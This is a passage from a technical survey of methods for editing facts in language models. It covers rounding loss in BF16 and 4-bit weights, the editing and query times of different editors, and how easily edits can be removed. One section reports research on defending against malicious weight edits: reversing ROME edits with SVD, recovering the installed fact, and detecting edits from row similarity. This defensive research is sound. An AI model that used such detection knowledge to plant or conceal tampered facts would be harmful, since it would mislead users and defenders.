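Subtracting a merged edit may not restore the original weights exactly, because of rounding. Many models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2, and multiples of 1/256 between 1/2 and 1. Suppose a weight is 1 and an edit adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds back to 1, so merging leaves the weight unchanged. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.996 instead of the original 1. Keeping a copy of the original matrix avoids this problem, but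 takes 134 megabytes for one layer of GPT-J.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies defence against malicious edits when the defender has the edited model but neither the original weights nor the edit prompt.

Their reversal method relies on ROME's change being unusually strong for a single direction. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

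W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the ROME update. The method deletes the few strongest components. The table gives results for 310 ROME edits. An answer counts as restored if the next token matches the unedited model's.

| Model | Answer restored, one piece deleted | Best result | Pieces deleted for best result | New object still given |
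|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

Deleting an edit is easier than recovering the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, a reversal changed the model's answer for the headquarters of the Hellenic Army from Glasgow back to Athens. In Llama 3, a reversal gave Tim Tebow's team as the New York Jets, where the unedited model had written New York Mets. The strongest components of W also contain some of what W held before the edit, so deleting them could do damage. Llama 3 did about as well on six language tasks after reversal as it did with the edit in place, but it was not compared with the original model.

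The method is less practical for other editors. For single MEMIT edits, its best results were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral-7B. Reversing AlphaEdit's projected changes required deleting 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. Storing the 20,480 numbers is a much better option for anyone who expects to undo edits.

Youssef and colleagues also recovered the new object from the edited weights. Their program, EditScope, inserts an edited matrix into the model, feeds in five meaningless tokens, and trains one layer to output the object that the edit installed. After training on 600 edits, it output the correct object for 99.4% of unseen ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. EditScope needs sample edits from the same editor and model, so a defender has to guess which editor the attacker used. Its accuracy on AlphaEdit edits was below 3%.

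A ROME edit can be detectable even without such training. The update adds some multiple of the same vector to each row of W. In the GPT models, more than 80% of these multiples had the same sign, so the rows became more alike. For one relation in GPT-2 XL, their average similarity rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3, the signs were split about evenly, and the edits weren't detectable with this test.

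### Small changes that rounding erases

The identity (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx applies to the merged weights only if the computer can store W + BA exactly. BF16 rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size.

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured how much of a LoRA update was lost to rounding when stored in the weights of Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model. The median update to a weight was 1.5% of one rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights changed after rounding. The table compares the size (Frobenius norm) of the update before and after storage.

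| Storage format | Share of the change that survived |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% |
| Mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release | 7% |
| The 4-bit weights in that release | 0% |

The surviving part differed from the trained change in direction as well as size. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.26 in BF16, because rounding keeps changes that are large relative to their weights, whether or not they matter to the model's behaviour. Smaller updates lost more, and early in training, when the LoRA was smallest, only 7% of it would have survived in BF16.

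Sandha and colleagues' remedy is to round the merged weights at every training step, so the training loss reflects the model people will run. This trains the part of the update that survives rounding, though it doesn't increase how much survives. The resulting BF16 model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, up from 60.7. A standard LoRA trained on the same data kept the same share of its update but lost most of its gain after merging.

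In 4-bit models, rounding can erase the update entirely. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports that the accuracy of merged models fell back to about that of the unadapted ones (75.6% against 74.0%, and 74.4% against 73.9%). The typical change was 45 to 200 times too small to move a weight to the next representable value. Rounding can also alter a model's output without erasing the update. In the video generator described in *Sol-H3* (2026), merging in BF16 cut the running time from 26.3 to 24.8 seconds but changed a character's hairstyle and left grid-like patterns in the picture.

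These measurements come from trained LoRAs, and a ROME edit is probably much less fragile. If a ROME update is the strongest component of GPT-2 XL's edited matrix, its singular value should be at least about as large as any in the original W. W has 1,600 singular values, so the largest is at least 1/√1600, or 2.5%, of its Frobenius norm. Sandha and colleagues' LoRA was about 0.009% of the norm of the weights it changed. By this rough estimate, the ROME edit is more than 250 times as large relative to the weights it changes, and most of it should survive in BF16.

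The estimate is less reliable for Llama 3, where the strongest piece had a similarity of only 0.20 with the update, and for 4-bit weights, whose steps are far coarser. If the final model must be in 4 bits, it is probably better to edit the 16-bit original and compress it afterwards. The 16-bit weights lie between the 4-bit values, so even a small change pushes some of them across a rounding boundary. A small change to weights already in 4 bits is lost in rounding because they start exactly on those values.

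## Editing time and inference time of the main kinds of editor

ROME and MEMIT take a few seconds of computation to edit each fact and do not slow inference afterward. Editors that leave the original weights unchanged are often quicker to update, but most of them add computation to every query, including queries unrelated to an edited fact.

### How editors work without changing the weights

GRACE adds a lookup table to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*). The key is the layer's input vector for the edited prompt. The value is a replacement output, trained so that the model gives the new answer. For each query, GRACE measures the distance between the layer's input vector and every key. If the vector is within the nearest key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise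 the layer runs as usual.

In models that generate text, GRACE makes this replacement at the last token of the prompt, whereas ROME uses the last token of the subject. The vector at the prompt's last token reflects the whole wording, so a paraphrase is more likely to miss a GRACE entry than a ROME edit.

A larger radius catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts, so GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. If a new edit lands near an entry with the same answer, that entry's radius grows. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a second entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. GRACE needed 137 entries for a thousand edits to T5-small, a 60-million-parameter question-answering model. It needed 1,341 entries to correct 1,392 sentences in GPT-2 XL, because nearly every edit had its own target sentence.

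Other editors store the new facts in different places:

- SERAC, also by Mitchell and colleagues, keeps a list of edits and trains two extra networks. A classifier checks whether a query falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a smaller second model answers using that edit, and otherwise the original model answers.
- WISE copies the down-projection matrix of one MLP layer and trains the edits into the copy. A router then chooses between the copy and the original for each query.
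- MELO matches queries to stored keys as GRACE does, but a match switches on a LoRA module instead of replacing an output.
- Transformer-Patcher, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, adds a trained neuron to the last MLP layer for each mistake it corrects.
- SCR keeps the facts as text, and filters what it retrieves before adding it to the prompt.

Transformer-Patcher should add the least inference time, because it widens existing matrices without adding sequential steps. Each patch adds one term to Geva and colleagues' sum over neurons. Ten thousand patches would add about 82 million parameters to GPT-J, or 1.4% of the model.

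### Time per query

T5-small ran 1.32 times slower with GRACE than without it. Hartvigsen and colleagues ran the test ten times with 5,000 edits each, and GRACE's table grew to about 4,500 entries. The slowdown stayed the same as the table grew, because the hardware compares a query with all the keys in one operation. They expect this to hold until the table outgrows the available memory.

Retrieval takes longer at inference than weight editing. Ren and colleagues timed 50-token answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model took 0.83 seconds per query, whether it had received 100 edits or 1,000. With SCR, which retrieves stored facts, it took 1.67 seconds with 100 facts and 1.75 with 1,000, about twice as long. Retrieving ten facts instead of one added less than 0.1 seconds, so most of the delay must come from the fixed time spent searching and filtering rather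 than from reading a longer prompt.

Liu and colleagues' paper on sequential editing compares more editors after 10,000 CounterFact edits. "Edited weights" in the table is their batch-equivalent AlphaEdit, but any editor that only changes W should take the same time. IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt. Like WISE, MEMOIR uses a side memory, but it assigns each edit to a different subset of that memory's parameters.

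| Editor | LLaMA3-8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | Memory, LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | 0.32 s | 0.20 s | 0.07 s | 36 GB |
| WISE | 0.38 s | 0.25 s | 0.08 s | 37 GB |
| MEMOIR | 0.47 s | 0.28 s | 0.14 s | 39 GB |
| GRACE | 0.55 s | 0.33 s | 0.16 s | 36 GB |
| SERAC | 0.62 s | 0.45 s | 0.17 s | 37 GB |
| IKE | 1.28 s | 0.71 s | 0.32 s | 46 GB |

At inference, WISE is 14% to 25% slower than a model with edited weights. IKE takes about four times as long as a model with edited weights, because the model has to read examples in the prompt before every answer.

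*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the previous paper, reports a larger slowdown for SERAC. On an A6000 GPU, SERAC took 0.81 seconds per prompt on LLaMA3-8B and 0.32 on GPT-2 XL. Edited weights again took 0.32 and 0.07 seconds, so SERAC took 2.5 and 4.6 times as long. Since the two papers' times for edited weights agree, the discrepancy probably comes from how each team set up SERAC or from how many queries reached its second model.

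The GRACE figures may also depend heavily on the software. GRACE made LLaMA3-8B 72% slower in the table, but its lookup reads little data. Even if each of 10,000 keys has 14,336 entries, the width of LLaMA3's MLP layers, the keys take up only 0.57 GB in 32-bit precision. The model's weights take up about 16 GB in 16-bit precision, and the GPU has to read them for every token. By this estimate, reading the keys should add only about 4% to the time per token, so a more efficient program could probably remove most of the delay.

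### Time per edit

In 2022, Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 edits to GPT-J. MEMIT took 7.44 hours, ROME 12.29 hours and MEND 98 seconds. MEND's time excludes training its hypernetwork, and after 10,000 edits MEND hardly changed the model's answers. Running MEMIT's value searches in parallel should shorten the 7.44 hours.

Later studies used other models and tasks. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited three code-writing models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters to stop them recommending outdated Python library functions. Their tests included MALMEN, a hypernetwork editor like MEND, and AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA that gives more capacity to the layers where it matters most. In the geometry paper, Liu and colleagues introduced GEDIT, a locate-and-edit method that blocks changes in the directions keys use most.

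| Measured by | Model | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | MEND 0.01, MEMIT 2.7, ROME 4.4 |
| Hartvigsen and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GRACE 0.13, fine-tuning 0.26, MEND 0.63, ROME 0.64 |
| Lin and colleagues | Three code models, RTX 4090 | MALMEN under 1, AdaLoRA 4.8, ROME 7.6, PMET 21.2 |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SCR 0, AlphaEdit 14.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-J and LLaMA3-8B, A6000 | GEDIT 4.3 |

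Times are only comparable within a row. ROME took 0.64 seconds on GPT-2 XL but 7.6 on code models at most twice that size, so hardware and settings clearly matter a lot. The 0.13 seconds for GRACE looks too low. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe 100 steps of gradient descent per edit, which would leave 1.3 milliseconds per step, while one pass through the much smaller GPT-2 medium took about 20 milliseconds in Hu and colleagues' tests. Either the gradient descent usually stopped early or the timing left out part of it. Lin and colleagues used 30 steps for GRACE, and their memory-based and fine-tuning methods took between 2.0 and 5.2 seconds per edit.

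Some editors also need one-off computation before the first edit. MALMEN has to train its hypernetwork, and Lin and colleagues used half of their test set at a time for this. Locate-and-edit methods need the key covariance C. In their work on GEDIT, Liu and colleagues estimated key statistics from 10 million samples. For GPT-J, each key adds 16,384² products to C, or 268 million per layer, and the model has to run as far as layer 8 to produce the keys that MEMIT needs. Together, these steps take about 3.4 billion multiplications per token for MEMIT's six layers, a little over half of a full pass through the model. Ten million tokens would therefore take about as much computation as running GPT-J on 6 million. C takes up 1.07 GB per layer in 32-bit precision.

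Editing facts one at a time with MEMIT takes more computation than editing them in a batch, because MEMIT inverts a matrix in each edited layer for every edit instead of once for the whole batch. In GPT-J this matrix has 16,384 rows and columns, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of its size. GEDIT reduces this work by leaving out the r directions it protects, so the matrix has only d − r rows, where d is the length of a key. If r were half of d, inversion would take an eighth of the work.

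GEDIT finished 10,000 single edits in 12 hours on GPT-J and on LLaMA3-8B, faster than AlphaEdit. Updating the old matrix inverse instead of recomputing it would also save time, but Liu and colleagues found with their batch-equivalent editor that this causes rounding errors to build up.

### How many queries it takes to recover the editing time

An edit that takes E seconds longer to make and saves d seconds per query recovers its cost after

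n = E/d

queries. The next table is illustrative. It sets E to MEMIT's 2.7 seconds on GPT-J, as if the alternative took no time to update, and takes d from the GPT-J times that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Alternative to MEMIT | Extra time per query (d) | Queries to recover one edit |
|---|---|---|
| WISE | 0.05 s | 54 |
| MEMOIR | 0.08 s | 34 |
| GRACE | 0.13 s | 21 |
| SERAC | 0.25 s | 11 |
| IKE | 0.51 s | 5 |

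These numbers mix a 2022 editing time with 2026 query times. They also favour the alternatives, because they leave out the time it takes to train WISE or add an entry to GRACE. If adding a GRACE entry took as long as a MEMIT edit, E would be zero and MEMIT would take less total time from the first query.

Ren and colleagues measured AlphaEdit and SCR on the same model. AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds per edit but saved 0.84 seconds per query compared with SCR, so it made up its editing time after about 17 queries. At the earlier estimate of 0.83 milliseconds per token, a bottleneck adapter adds about 0.04 seconds to a 50-token answer. Even if training the adapter took no time, a 2.7-second MEMIT edit would make up its editing time after about 65 such answers.

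The delay per query hardly depends on how many facts are stored, but editing time grows with every fact. For 10,000 edits, MEMIT would take less total time than GRACE after about 206,000 queries. A service that answers a million queries a day would reach that point in five hours. Someone who asks a model on a laptop 50 questions a day would need 11 years, and many of the facts would probably be out of date by then.

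A second of editing may also matter less than a second of inference, because editing can run in the background on a copy of the model, while a slower answer keeps a user waiting. But a fact added to SCR is available immediately, which matters if the model is currently giving false answers. SCR also suits facts that change often, because a weight editor needs another E seconds for each change.

### Answer quality and removal

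Models edited with any weight editor have the same inference speed, but some editors ruin the model. In the geometry paper, Liu and colleagues tested editors by making 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, one at a time. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top prediction, and measured specificity as the share of neighbour prompts the model answered correctly.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
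|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.5% | 21.3% |
| SERAC | 60.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GRACE | 96.2% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| MELO | 92.4% | 17.4% | 15.2% |
| WISE | 82.3% | 47.4% | 20.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GEDIT | 98.4% | 68.4% | 20.6% |

GEDIT does best here and AlphaEdit worst, although neither changes inference time. The memory-based editors avoid a total collapse but mostly fail on paraphrases, except for WISE after 2,000 edits. In the sequential-editing paper, WISE's generalisation on the same model was only 22.5% after 10,000 edits, compared with 71.4% for batch-equivalent AlphaEdit.

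IKE reached 51.2% on paraphrases in that comparison and 100% on the edited prompts. Its efficacy was only 75.3% on GPT-J and 61.0% on GPT-2 XL, older models that are less able to use information in a prompt. Retrieval is therefore a better option for recent models than for those two, on which Meng and colleagues developed ROME. SCR's large lead on follow-up questions may justify its delay for users who need the model to reason from a new fact.

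GRACE's main strength is that it doesn't change unrelated answers. Ren and colleagues measured how often an edited model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, token for token. After a single edit, all answers were unchanged with GRACE, compared with 65% with SCR, 52% with WISE, 21% with AlphaEdit and 3% with ROME. GRACE suits a fault that always appears with the same prompt, where exact matching is an advantage.

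ROME and MEMIT work particularly badly on code. Lin and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-Coder used the up-to-date function after an edit. The rephrased prompts used different code for the same task. The last column shows how often the model kept its original function choice in unrelated code.

| Editor | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Unrelated code unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 43.8% |
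| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 91.4% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 88.1% |

ROME did no better than the unedited model, which scored 2.7% on the edited prompts. Lin and colleagues attribute this to code having no clear subject to use as a key, unlike a sentence about the Space Needle. Their method, AdaLoRA-L, trains only layers that matter for the function in question and skips those that matter for all functions. It takes 3.8 seconds per edit, plus a one-off 52 to 189 seconds to identify the layers to skip. Its changes are low-rank and linear, so they can be merged into the model's weights, which makes it a strong alternative to ROME on this task.

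An even simpler approach is to correct the output. REPLACEAPI scans each finished completion for outdated function names, replaces any it finds and has the model continue from there. On the edited prompts it got the function right 97.8% of the time, but the whole line right only 22.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for AdaLoRA-L. A new function often needs different arguments, and swapping the name doesn't teach the model what they are. Because the scan needs a finished completion, the program also can't show code as the model writes it, even when there is nothing to correct.

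An edit is easiest to remove when it is stored separately from other edits. Removing one means deleting a line of text in SCR, a module in MELO, or a neuron in Transformer-Patcher. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that users can inspect a GRACE table and undo edits without touching the model. However, the 137 entries in the T5 test each covered about seven edits on average, so deleting an entry would usually undo several edits. WISE stores many edits in the same copied matrix, and discarding that copy removes them all.

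ROME and MEMIT edits are harder to remove individually. Subtracting the saved update reverses the most recent edit, apart from rounding error. But each later edit used keys and residuals from a model that already included the earlier ones, so removing an old edit can also affect newer ones. If a fact is likely to be withdrawn, it is safer to keep it in a GRACE table or an SCR store and write it into the weights only once it is settled.
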